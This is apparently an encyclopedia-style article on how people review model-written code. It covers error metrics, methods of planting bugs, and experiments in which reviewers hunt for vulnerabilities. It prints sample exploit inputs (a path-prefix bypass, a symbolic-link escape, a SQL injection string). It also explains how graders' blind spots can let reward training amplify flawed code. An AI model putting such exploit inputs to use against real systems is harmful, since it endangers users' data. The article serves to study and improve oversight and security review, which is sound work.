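# Human review of model-written code for bugs and security flaws

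## What reviewers of model-written code are asked to do, and how their errors are counted

In code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Software companies and volunteer projects did this routinely long before language models could write code. Models now write a good deal of code, and review lets a person check it before it is used. The reviewers are either programmers who intend to use the code or paid graders whose ratings are used to train the model. Both groups miss faults, and researchers have tried several ways to measure how many.

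### What a reviewer sees

A program often has many thousands of lines spread over many files, and programmers seldom rewrite all of it. Instead they make changes that add, delete or alter some lines. Before a change takes effect, its author submits it for review (many projects call this a pull request). The reviewer opens it in a tool that displays a "diff", which shows the affected lines with the old and new text marked. The reviewer comments on particular lines, waits for the author to answer or revise, and finally approves the change or lets it drop. The reviewer doesn't see the rest of the program without opening it separately.

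Review used to take much more work. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method used at IBM, which Fagan called inspection. A good team had four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each studied the material alone, using checklists of the kinds of error found in recent inspections. Then they met, and one of them talked the others through the work, covering every piece of logic at least once, at roughly 150 lines of code an hour. Sessions lasted no more than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that. The meeting was "just to find errors", and nobody was supposed to redesign anything in it. Afterwards the coder fixed the errors and the moderator made sure that all of them were gone.

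Code review today is lighter than it used to be. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examines the logs of about nine million changes that Google's programmers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one. The median time from submission to approval was under four hours. Reviewers never met; they worked in a web tool that also showed the results of automatic checks and tests. In a five-week sample from late 2016, the median programmer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing other people's changes.

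The purpose of review has shifted too, though people disagree about how far. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that it was great if reviewers found bugs, but that the company had introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. *Critique*, a book chapter on Google's review tool by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, also gives readability and maintainability as the main goal. At Microsoft, however, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, by Bird and Bacchelli, found that programmers and managers still named finding defects as the main reason for review, although fewer of the hundreds of review comments it examined concerned defects than those expectations implied. So a reviewer who checks that a change is clear and fits the project, but approves it with a security hole, may have done the job much as colleagues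 understand it. An experiment that asks the same person to hunt for flaws sets a different task, so its results may not show what ordinary code review catches.

### Two jobs: using the code and grading it

A programmer who asks a model for code is the first person to review it. The code may arrive as a suggested line in the editor, an answer in a chat window or a complete pull request, and the programmer can accept, edit or reject it. Ordinary code review assumes that the author understands the code and the reviewer does not yet. When a model writes the code, the person who submits it may never have understood it in detail. Some projects also require a colleague to review the change.

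Graders receive a request and one or more answers from the model, and they score the answers. They have no project to run the code in and will never use it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the graders who worked for OpenAI, contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. When asked to write out what was wrong with a piece of code, they took a median of about fifty minutes per example. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

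Developers use the graders' ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that can already produce plausible text, have it write several answers to the same request, and ask graders to score or rank them. They use these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a grader would rate any given answer. The first model then writes many more answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Graders see only a sample of the answers, and the reward model's predictions stand in for their ratings on the rest.

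Suppose graders tend to pass a certain kind of faulty code because it looks tidy and runs on the obvious input. The reward model learns to score such code highly, and the adjustment step makes the first model write more of it. Random grading errors partly cancel out over many ratings, but a fault that nearly every grader overlooks remains, and training can amplify it. McAleese and colleagues call people's limited ability to assess a model's output a fundamental limitation of RLHF, and they warn that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in the ratings could produce dangerous models. They did not measure the damage because training whole models on better and worse ratings and comparing their code was too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs yields a better model, but note that it might not, because tools that help graders could introduce consistent biases.

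A programmer's miss, by contrast, usually stays in one program, where a test, a colleague or an angry user may still find it.

### One function, two holes

Code can contain functional bugs, which make a program do something other than what the user asked for, and vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to cause harm. Someone who tries out a program will tend to run into its functional bugs. Vulnerabilities often occur in programs that work correctly in normal use, and finding one requires thinking of an input that no honest user would supply.

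A small task shows the difference. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set it in an experiment on programmers who had, or did not have, a model to help them. The programmer has to write a Python function that takes the path of a file (its address on the computer) and returns the file, but must refuse any file outside the directory `/safedir`. Such a function might sit behind a website that lets visitors download documents, with the visitor supplying the path. Here is a typical solution:

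```python
import os

def open_safe_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(full_path)
    raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
```

The first line of the function turns the path into an absolute path and resolves any `..` steps, each of which means "go up one directory". The next line checks that the absolute path begins with the characters `/safedir`. If it does, the function opens the file; otherwise, it stops with an error.

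| Path given to the function | Where the file really is | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | inside | opens it, rightly |
| `/etc/passwd` | outside | refuses, rightly |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | outside | refuses, rightly |
| `/safedir_other/file` | outside | opens it, wrongly |
| `/safedir/shortcut`, a link to `/etc/passwd` | outside | opens it, wrongly |

The fourth path passes the check because `startswith` only compares characters, and `/safedir_other` begins with the same eight characters as `/safedir`. The fifth passes because `shortcut` is a symbolic link, an entry in one directory that points to a file somewhere else. The link's own path is inside `/safedir`, so it passes the check, and the computer then follows the link and opens the target. This flaw is harder to exploit than the other because an attacker needs some way to place a link in the directory.

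Closing both holes takes two repairs. Programmers can replace `abspath` with `realpath`, which follows links to their real destination, and compare the paths directory by directory with `commonpath`. McAleese and colleagues used this task to illustrate their critic, a model trained to point out errors in code. The critic identified the similar directory name and the symbolic link, and recommended `commonpath`. But `commonpath` compares only the text of the paths, so without `realpath` it leaves the link hole open. A reviewer can therefore find a flaw and still approve an incomplete repair.

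The models in the experiment by Perry and colleagues often wrote worse code than the example above. They frequently checked that the path began with `/safedir` but typically did not resolve it first, which lets the third path in the table through as well.

The mistake also occurs in released software. In 2025 a security researcher read the public source code of a program from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The program gives an AI system access to files on a user's computer, within directories the user has allowed. The researcher recounts in Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* that the program checked those directories with a `startsWith` comparison. It is unclear whether a person or a model wrote that line. A public database of vulnerabilities has an entry for each hole, both from July 2025: OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation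 Bypass via Colliding Path* (2025) covers the similar directory name, and OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass via Prefix Matching* (2025) covers the symbolic link.

The example also shows that functional bugs and security flaws can overlap. The user's request rules out files outside `/safedir`, so one could fairly call either hole a functional bug. To separate the two, Perry and colleagues scored a solution as correct if it opened files in `/safedir`, and they counted every restriction on access as a matter of security. By that definition, the function above is correct but only partly secure. If they had counted access restrictions as part of correctness, the same code would have raised the count of functional bugs.

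### The ways of being wrong

A reviewer who has to accept or reject a change can make two mistakes.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Change is flawed | false acceptance | flaw caught |
| Change is sound | correct approval | false alarm |

A false acceptance is the approval of flawed code, and a false alarm is a report of a flaw that does not exist. Recall is the share of existing flaws that a reviewer or tool finds, so a reviewer with a recall of 0.5 misses half.

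The literature uses "false positive" for two opposite errors, so a reader who moves between papers can easily get a result backwards. In a study of people who judge whether code works, "positive" may mean that the code is fine, so a false positive is a bug that the reviewer approved. In a study of scanners, which are programs that search code for vulnerabilities, "positive" means that the scanner found a flaw, so a false positive is a false alarm. A high false positive rate means that reviewers are too trusting under the first definition, but that the scanner flags too much sound code under the second.

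Recall means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would have perfect recall. Written comments involve the same trade-off: McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but that longer critiques also made more trivial complaints and reported more bugs that did not exist.

Calculating recall also requires knowing how many flaws there were. Fagan used the same measure under the name "error detection efficiency", and reasoned that if an inspection is 50% efficient and has found ten errors, ten remain. But calculating the efficiency requires knowing the total. His best figure comes from a program at the insurer Aetna, where inspections found 82% of the errors. That total included only errors found by inspections, tests and six months of use, so the true recall was at most 82%. The problem is worse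 for vulnerabilities, because a hole like the one in the `/safedir` function can sit in a working program for years without causing a complaint. Many experimenters avoid this problem by deliberately putting known flaws into code.

A reviewer's score also depends on whether flaws or changes are counted. A reviewer who spots the similar directory name in the `/safedir` function but misses the link has found one of two flaws, a recall of 0.5. If changes are counted, the same reviewer has rejected the only flawed change and scores 1.0. If the author then fixes only what the comment mentioned, the link flaw still goes into use.

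### What recall does to the code that gets through

Recall measures the share of flaws a reviewer catches. Someone who runs a project, or trains a model on ratings, cares more about the flaws that remain in the approved code, which also depend on how much of the incoming code is flawed.

If 20 of 100 changes are flawed, reviewers with a recall of 0.5, counted by changes, reject 10 of the flawed ones. If they also wrongly reject 10% of the 80 sound changes, they reject 8 of those. They approve the remaining 82 changes, of which 10, or about 12%, are flawed, compared with 20% without review.

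The next table varies the number of flawed changes and the recall, and keeps the false alarm rate at 10%. Each figure is the share of approved changes that are flawed.

| Flawed changes per 100 | Recall 0.25 | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.75 | Recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 20 | 17% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 36% | 27% | 16% | 7% |

Halving the number of flawed changes lowers the figure from 12% to about 6%, and so does halving the reviewers' misses (raising recall from 0.5 to 0.75). But if the number of flawed changes doubles to 40, the figure rises to 16% even if reviewers halve their misses.

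The odds that incoming code is flawed are 20 to 80 here, or 0.25. Review multiplies those odds by (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate), which for these reviewers is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. Review therefore cuts the odds by somewhat less than half, whatever their starting value, so the quality of approved code depends largely on its author, human or model. Review begins to make up for a poor author only at a recall of around 0.9, where it cuts the odds ninefold.

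The calculation assumes that recall stays the same as the share of flawed code varies. This may not hold for human reviewers, who could become more careful after a run of bad code or less careful after a run of good code. The calculation also leaves out rejected changes that are fixed and resubmitted.

False alarms raise the percentage of approved code that is flawed, even when no more flaws get through. If the reviewers rejected 30% of the sound changes, that percentage would rise from 12% to 15%, although the number of flawed changes approved would still be ten. When a model helps a team submit twice as many changes of the same quality, the percentage stays at 12% but the number of flawed changes in use doubles.

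How often reviewers are right to reject a change also depends on the share of changes that are flawed. In the first example the reviewers rejected 18 changes, 8 of them sound. On a project where only 5 changes in 100 are flawed, the same reviewers would reject on average 2.5 flawed changes and 9.5 sound ones, so about one rejection in five would be right. In an experiment with 100 samples, half of them flawed, they would reject on average 25 flawed samples and 5 sound ones, so five rejections in six would be right.

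## How bugs are planted to measure what reviewers miss

A project's own records can't show its reviewers' recall, because the records leave out the flaws everyone missed. Similarly, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) explains that nobody can directly measure how good a set of tests is, because the faults in a program are unknown beforehand.

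To measure what reviewers miss, experimenters put a flaw in some code, record what they did, and give the code to reviewers who haven't seen the record. If ten reviewers read the same function and six report the flaw, recall on that flaw is 0.6. The result applies to accidental flaws only if reviewers miss both kinds about equally often, which depends a good deal on how the experimenters make the planted ones.

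### Flaws written by hand

The simplest method is to have a programmer put bugs into working code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an experiment on how people review code labeled as written by a language model. They took four Python files from two popular open-source projects and cut each down to about 77 lines that could stand alone. They then inserted faults of kinds listed in a published classification, such as a wrong variable or a call to the wrong function, while keeping the code valid Python. They tracked the reviewers' eyes but did not measure who found the faults.

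Another team can't easily repeat this procedure, because it depends on someone's sense of what a realistic mistake looks like. The choice of which flaws to keep matters too. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, examined the Siemens programs, seven small C programs that researchers had reused for years. Ten people had written faults for these programs, mostly without seeing one another's work, and had tried to make the faults as realistic as possible. The original experimenters then dropped about 38% of the faults because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch.

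### Flaws made by rule

Mutation plants bugs using fixed rules, called mutation operators, instead of a programmer's judgement. A tool applies each rule wherever it fits in the code, and each application produces a separate faulty copy, called a mutant. Andrews and colleagues used four kinds of rule: change a whole number to 0, 1, −1 or a neighbouring value; swap an operator such as `+` or `<` for another of the same class; reverse the condition in an `if` or `while` statement; and delete a statement.

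Here is a function that computes the price of an order and takes 5 off for ten items or more:

```python
def order_total(quantity, price):
    total = quantity * price
    if quantity >= 10:
        total = total - 5
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    return total
```

| Rule | Original line | Mutated line | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap an operator | `if quantity >= 10:` | `if quantity > 10:` | an order of exactly ten gets no discount |
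| Change a number | `total = total - 5` | `total = total - 4` | every discount is 1 too small |
| Reverse a condition | `if quantity >= 10:` | `if not quantity >= 10:` | small orders get the discount and large ones don't |

Programmers use mutants mainly to find weaknesses in their tests. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Suppose each item costs 2 and the programmer tests an order of 3 items and an order of 12. The original function returns 6 and 19. With the smaller discount the larger order costs 20, and with the reversed condition the smaller order costs 1, so the tests kill both mutants. The mutant with `>` still returns 6 and 19 and survives, so the mutation score is 2/3. If reviewers check the mutants instead, the share they catch is their recall on the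 mutants.

Some mutants aren't faulty. If a tool changes `total < 0` to `total <= 0` in a check that resets negative totals to 0, the only new case sets a total of 0 to 0, so the function behaves exactly as before. No test can detect such an "equivalent" mutant, and in a review experiment, a reviewer who rightly approves it appears to have missed a bug. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so Andrews and colleagues treated a mutant as equivalent if it survived all of the more than a thousand tests they had for that program.

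Mutation is appealing because it takes little effort and is repeatable. Andrews and colleagues got 11,379 working mutants from one program of 5,905 lines, and anyone who applies the same rules to the same program will get the same mutants.

### Real bugs put back

Experimenters can also reuse mistakes that programmers really made. Just and colleagues searched the change histories of five Java programs and found 1,179 changes that the developers had marked as bug fixes. For 836 of these, they could compile the code from both before and after the change. For 437 of those, they had a test that failed before the fix because of the bug and passed afterwards. In 357 of those, they could separate the fix from unrelated edits. They then reversed each of these fixes to put the bug back into otherwise up-to-date code.

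Old bugs can be hard to reproduce. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an earlier team could reproduce only 52% of the faults in curated collections from deep-learning software.

For security flaws, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used confirmed vulnerabilities at Airbnb, the home-rental company where both researchers work. Outside researchers, hired testers and the company's own engineers had reported them. The two researchers had a model check the code just before and just after each fix took effect, and kept the 49 cases where the vulnerability was present before and gone afterwards. This gave them snapshots of a code base, each with a known vulnerability. They also looked for the pull requests that had introduced the vulnerabilities, which the reports did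 not record. An AI tool proposed candidates, one of the two researchers checked them, and they kept 40. They left out vulnerabilities that took several pull requests to create, for instance when one change added the dangerous code and a later one switched it on.

Bugs from a project's history are natural, but they include only the ones that someone found. A reviewer's recall on them is therefore probably higher than it would be on all the flaws in the project.

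### Flaws written by models

A language model might imitate mistakes that come from misunderstanding a program, which a rule that changes one symbol can't do. In *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) split Java methods into chunks and searched 130,000 real bugs, paired with their fixes, for code resembling each chunk. They showed a model the closest matches as examples and asked it to write a faulty version of the chunk, called a mutant. They also trained some of the models further on mutants that behaved like real bugs. In one case, the matching bug confused columns with rows, and the model wrote a mutant that counted a dataset's columns where the original counted its rows.

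They compared the mutants with 1,991 real Java bugs, for which they had tests that failed because of the bug. With their method, these tests also detected mutants for 92.6% of the bugs, against 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier ways of using models. A stricter measure, the Ochiai coefficient, compares which tests fail:

tests that fail on both ÷ √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the real bug)

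If a real bug makes 4 tests fail, a mutant makes 9 fail, and 3 tests fail in both cases, the coefficient is 3/√36, or 0.5. Identical sets of failing tests give 1. The average for the new method was 0.38, so even its mutants typically broke a rather different set of tests from the real bug.

Models can also aim for bugs that tests don't catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined 65 model-written mutants that had survived an extended set of tests. The researchers judged that 49 had serious bugs in unusual cases, such as a search for an empty piece of text. Nine were equivalent to the original, and the other seven differed from it only where the task was unclear, such as a request to merge three dictionaries that didn't say which value to keep if a key occurred twice. If reviewers were shown all 65, counting every approval as a miss would therefore be wrong, or at least unfair,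 for about a quarter of the mutants.

### Tampering with a model's answers

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written for real users, a procedure they call tampering. For each bug, the contractor wrote an explanation as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. Graders later used that explanation as the reference when judging whether a review had found the bug.

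The contractors also had to show that each bug was hard to spot. They ran an AI critic on the code three times, and the bug qualified if the critic missed it at least once. The researchers twice replaced the critic with a newer version and did not strictly enforce the rule. They report that the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for the critics and for the research team. Contractors who later reviewed tampered code caught far fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did.

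The filter mostly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. If the critic finds a bug half the time, it has a 7/8 chance of missing it at least once in three tries, which is enough for the bug to qualify. A bug that the critic finds 80% of the time still qualifies about half the time.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into model-written code, so that critiques could be judged against a known flaw. Many unedited answers contain no serious bug, and when nobody has established what is wrong with the code, graders may miss the same important bug as the critique or prefer a critique for its style. Two graders agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when the code had a known inserted bug. The contractor who planted a bug also rated critiques of that code, including their own explanation of the bug, which they tended to rate more generously than independent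 graders did.

### Estimating how many natural bugs remain

A team can use planted bugs to estimate how many natural bugs a program contains, a method known as error seeding. Suppose the team plants 10 bugs and asks reviewers to find everything they can. The reviewers report 6 of the planted bugs and 9 natural ones. Their recall on the planted bugs is 6/10, or 0.6. If they also found 0.6 of the natural bugs, the program had 9/0.6 = 15 natural bugs, and 6 remain. In general:

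natural bugs ≈ natural bugs found × (bugs planted / planted bugs found)

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

The estimate assumes that planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find. The next table shows what happens when they aren't. In every row, the team finds 6 of 10 planted bugs and 9 natural ones, so it always concludes that 6 natural bugs remain.

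| Planted bugs are | Real recall on natural bugs | Natural bugs in the program | Natural bugs remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| as hard to find as natural ones | 0.6 | 15 | 6 |
| harder to find | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| easier to find | 0.3 | 30 | 21 |

If the planted bugs are too easy to find, the team may release a program with more than three times as many bugs as it believes. If they are too hard to find, the team keeps looking for bugs that aren't there.

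Ten planted bugs are also a small sample. If the true recall is 0.6 and each find is independent, reviewers will find between 4 and 8 of the 10 about nine times in ten. If they also find 9 natural bugs, the estimated total of natural bugs could then be anywhere from 11 to 23. False alarms distort the estimate too. If 2 of the 9 natural "bugs" are reviewers' mistakes, the estimate at 0.6 recall should have been about 12. If reviewers never notice path holes like those in the `/safedir` function and the team plants none, the method can't reveal them, because they affect neither count.

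### Whether planted bugs are as hard to find as natural ones

Andrews and colleagues used tests instead of reviewers to compare mutants with real and hand-written faults. They used the Siemens programs and Space, a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults found during testing and use. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and measured the share of faults and the share of mutants each set detected. In Space, the sets detected an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. In the Siemens programs, whose faults were written by hand, the share of faults detected was on average 22 percentage points lower than the share of mutants. A single test detected a real fault in Space 14% of the time and a hand-written Siemens fault only 3.5% of the time.

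Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants were about as hard to detect as real faults, and that hand-written faults were harder. Part of the gap is probably because the original experimenters dropped the easy faults. The study's weak point is that only one program had real faults, and it was also by far the largest.

Just and colleagues used their 357 real bugs to test whether tests that detect a bug also detect extra mutants. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it. For 73% of the bugs, the additional test also killed at least one mutant that the others had missed. For another 10% it killed none, but better rules might have helped. One of these bugs was a line that searched a name for its first dot when it needed the last. For the remaining 17%, they could think of no suitable rule. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression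 Testing* (2026) warns that standard rules may produce too many simple slips in arithmetic and logic, and too few faults in algorithms and data structures. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that test sets with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size, but the overall correlation was weak.

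All of this concerns tests, which run the code, whereas reviewers read it. A bug that is hard to find by testing can be easy to notice by reading, and vice versa. The mutant with `quantity > 10` gives the wrong result only for an order of exactly ten items, so few tests will catch it, but a reviewer who compares the line with "ten items or more" may notice the error immediately.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested language models rather than human reviewers, using code that describes computer chips. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a mutant made by applying a single rule, and a faulty version that a model had produced when asked to write the design. Twelve models reviewed the versions one at a time. They missed 28 of 504 model-made bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped symbol is easy to notice, whereas a model-made bug sits in code that was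 generated to look right.

Recall is 94% on natural bugs and 98% on mutants, a small difference that matters for error seeding. These reviewers would miss about 6 of every 100 natural bugs, but an estimate based on the mutants would be about 2. It isn't known whether people show the same gap, and the answer affects experiments that use mutants to measure how well people review model-written code.

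McAleese and colleagues compared their inserted bugs with bugs that graders had caught in ChatGPT's answers during ordinary training work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, and contractors' reviews of them were less often comprehensive. Inserted bugs may still not be a harder test than natural bugs overall, because the comparison group contained only bugs that a person had already caught, which were probably easier than average. Neither set includes the bugs that graders missed, which matter most for training. McAleese and colleagues say that inserted bugs have a quite different distribution from a model's natural errors. A critic they trained mostly on code with inserted bugs learned not to report several types of error that were rare among those bugs.

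They also checked whether tampering left an obvious trace, such as an odd style in the edited lines, by training models called classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small classifiers did poorly and larger ones steadily better, so there was probably no simple giveaway. A classifier's success also had little to do with whether a critic could find the bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This makes it less likely that reviewers could pick out tampered code by its style, but the contractors may still have inserted bugs that a model wouldn't write.

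### Reviewers who expect a flaw

Flaws are usually far more common in experiments than in real work. One file that Khojah and colleagues prepared had four planted faults and two pieces of deliberately poor style. Without this concentration of flaws, experimenters would have to pay people to read a lot of sound code for every flaw. But reviewers who notice that most samples are flawed may search harder than usual or reject code whenever they are in doubt, and either habit raises recall. They may also stop looking after they find one flaw, which lowers recall if there are more. Some experimenters who plant vulnerabilities therefore warn one group of reviewers but not another.

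Including sound code at least exposes reviewers who reject everything. Mahmud paired every flawed design with a sound one that met the same specification. Across all 114 pairs, the model GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of the flawed designs but also rejected 59% of the sound ones. Without the sound designs, it would have ranked among the best reviewers.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not tell their AI reviewers whether a vulnerability was present, but every case contained one, so they could measure only recall. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% of the vulnerabilities when it reviewed the pull requests that had introduced them, and 71% when it searched snapshots of the code base. For pull requests, it was told to report only new problems and to prefer missing a theoretical issue to raising a false alarm. For snapshots, it was told to do a thorough audit. The samples were small and not identical,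 but a gap that large suggests that recall depends on the flaws and the instructions as well as the reviewer.

Short samples also make these experiments less realistic. The code that McAleese and colleagues used was typically brief, with no other files to consult, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines. Khojah and colleagues removed code that depended on other files so that reviewers could finish within ten minutes. Reviewers of such samples don't have to trace how a change affects the rest of a program, so these experiments may miss flaws that arise from those effects. However, reviewers in a real project often know the code around the change, which participants in an experiment don't.

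### What counts as a find

Scoring is simple if a reviewer only has to say whether code is flawed, but the reviewer can be right for the wrong reason. Mahmud audited 1,309 correct rejections. Two of the twelve models under test judged the explanations, including their own, and a third settled disagreements. A person then checked every explanation the models labelled false. The explanations named the real defect in 94% of the rejections. But the weakest reviewer, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had a recall of 0.74 when it only had to reject flawed designs and 0.41 when it also had to explain the defect correctly.

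When reviewers write comments, someone has to judge whether they identify the planted bug. McAleese and colleagues showed graders a reference explanation of the bug and asked them to rate each critique from 1 (it definitely missed the bug) to 7 (it definitely included it). Graders agreed more often on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. The reference makes this judgement easier, which is one of the main practical advantages of planting bugs.

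Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had GPT-5.5 compare the findings with the original report and decide whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially reduced the problem. It could answer yes, no or unknown. GPT-5.5 was also one of the three models under test, so it judged its own reviews as well as those of the other two. In one case the report described a leak of private messages through one entry point to a service. Sonnet 4.6 reported eight problems, all missing permission checks on five related entry points, and GPT-5.5 scored the review as a miss. Some or all of the eight may have been real vulnerabilities that nobody had reported, so Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not count unmatched findings as false alarms. Experimenters who plant bugs in natural code face the same difficulty, because the code may already contain other flaws.

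Researchers need to check that planted bugs are real bugs. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of designs and found six in which the "buggy" version behaved the same as the correct one and failed its test only because of how the simulator handled timing or start-up. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed.

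## Experiments in which reviewers look for planted vulnerabilities

People wrote all the code in these experiments. The results still bear on model-written code because the reviewer's job is much the same. In both cases, the reviewer reads code that somebody else produced and has to notice, for example, that it trusts input it shouldn't. Models make that mistake too, as they did with the `/safedir` task, and a missing check looks the same in their code as in a person's.

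Other differences weaken the inference to model-written code. Models may tend to introduce different flaws from the ones researchers plant. Reviewers may trust a model's code more or less than a colleague's, and a colleague can explain what a line is for. A programmer who asked a model for code also knows what it should do, whereas the participants here had to work that out from the code and its comments.

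### Thirty reviewers and seven vulnerabilities

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which researchers hired 30 people to review a content management system (software for editing and publishing a website). The reviewers knew they were looking for security flaws. The small program had seven known vulnerabilities of three types. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a program's database queries. In cross-site scripting, a website passes an attacker's code to other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

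No reviewer found all seven vulnerabilities. Overall effectiveness was low and varied widely between reviewers, but neither more experience nor more education was associated with better results. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. Some of the variation may therefore come from how readily people report a suspicion, and a team that picks reviewers by how many real vulnerabilities they find may also be picking those who raise the most false alarms.

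### A check that nobody wrote

Most programmers review changes without being asked to think about security. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, measured how often such reviewers find a vulnerability, and how much more often they find it after a warning. They recruited programmers online and told them only that the study was about ways to improve code review. Of the 146 participants with usable reviews, 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

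Each participant reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random. In both, the program uses user input without checking that it is safe.

Eighty participants got a SQL injection. The program looks up an employee by building a command for its database, which in Python would look like this:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employee_id + "'"
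```

If a user enters `' OR '1'='1` as the ID, the first quotation mark ends the ID early. The query then returns every employee, because it matches anyone whose ID is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. Textbooks describe this attack in a similar form, so a reviewer can recognise it from the way the line joins pieces of text into a query.

The other 66 got a method that works out what an employee pays for extra days off. Here is a Python version:

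```python
def cost_of_vacation_days(days_to_buy, employee_level):
    multiplier = price_multiplier(employee_level)
    return days_to_buy * multiplier * 10
```

The first line names two inputs: the number of days the employee wants to buy and the employee's level in the company. The next line looks up a price multiplier for that level. The last line multiplies the days by the multiplier and by 10, so three days at a multiplier of 2 cost 60. Each line does what it should. But nothing stops an employee from asking for −3 days, and the cost is then −60, so the employee receives money instead of paying it. The repair is a check before the calculation:

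```python
    if days_to_buy < 1:
        raise ValueError("days_to_buy must be at least 1")
```

To find the flaw in the original, a reviewer has to think of unusual values that a user could send and work out what happens with them, because reading line by line won't reveal a mistake.

After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

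| Vulnerability | Reviewers | Found it in the first review | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Negative number of days | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

In total, 60 people missed the vulnerability even after the warning. Braz and colleagues write that reviewers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the negative number in the first review, but that figure is a ratio of odds (52 to 28 against 14 to 52). The probability of finding the SQL injection was about three times as high.

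The change also contained an ordinary functional bug that appeared only in an unusual case. Of the 66 people who reviewed the vacation-cost method, 37 found that bug and 14 found the vulnerability, so many of those who missed the negative number read carefully enough to find a different flaw in the same change.

Everyone who got the warning was reading the code for a second time, after answering a questionnaire that showed the study was about security. No group read the code twice without a warning, so rereading may account for some of the 20 extra finds.

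### Asking for a security review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by giving separate groups different instructions. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that let people register for a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the failed query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password, to a log file. The program also scrambled passwords with MD5 before storing them. MD5 is an old, fast method, so an attacker who steals the scrambled passwords can quickly test guesses against them.

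One group got no special instructions. The others heard that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of these groups also got a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
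| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to focus on security tripled the probability that they found at least one vulnerability, from 24% to 72%. Of the 117 people who got security instructions, 84 found one or more, compared with 8 of the 33 who did not get them. According to the abstract, the instructions made detection eight times as probable, but the results section correctly gives the eight as a ratio of odds. The odds were 84 to 33 with the instructions and 8 to 25 without them, a ratio of about eight.

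This is still a large effect for a short instruction. The size of the effect is uncertain for the logged password, because only one person found that flaw without being told to think about security, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs.

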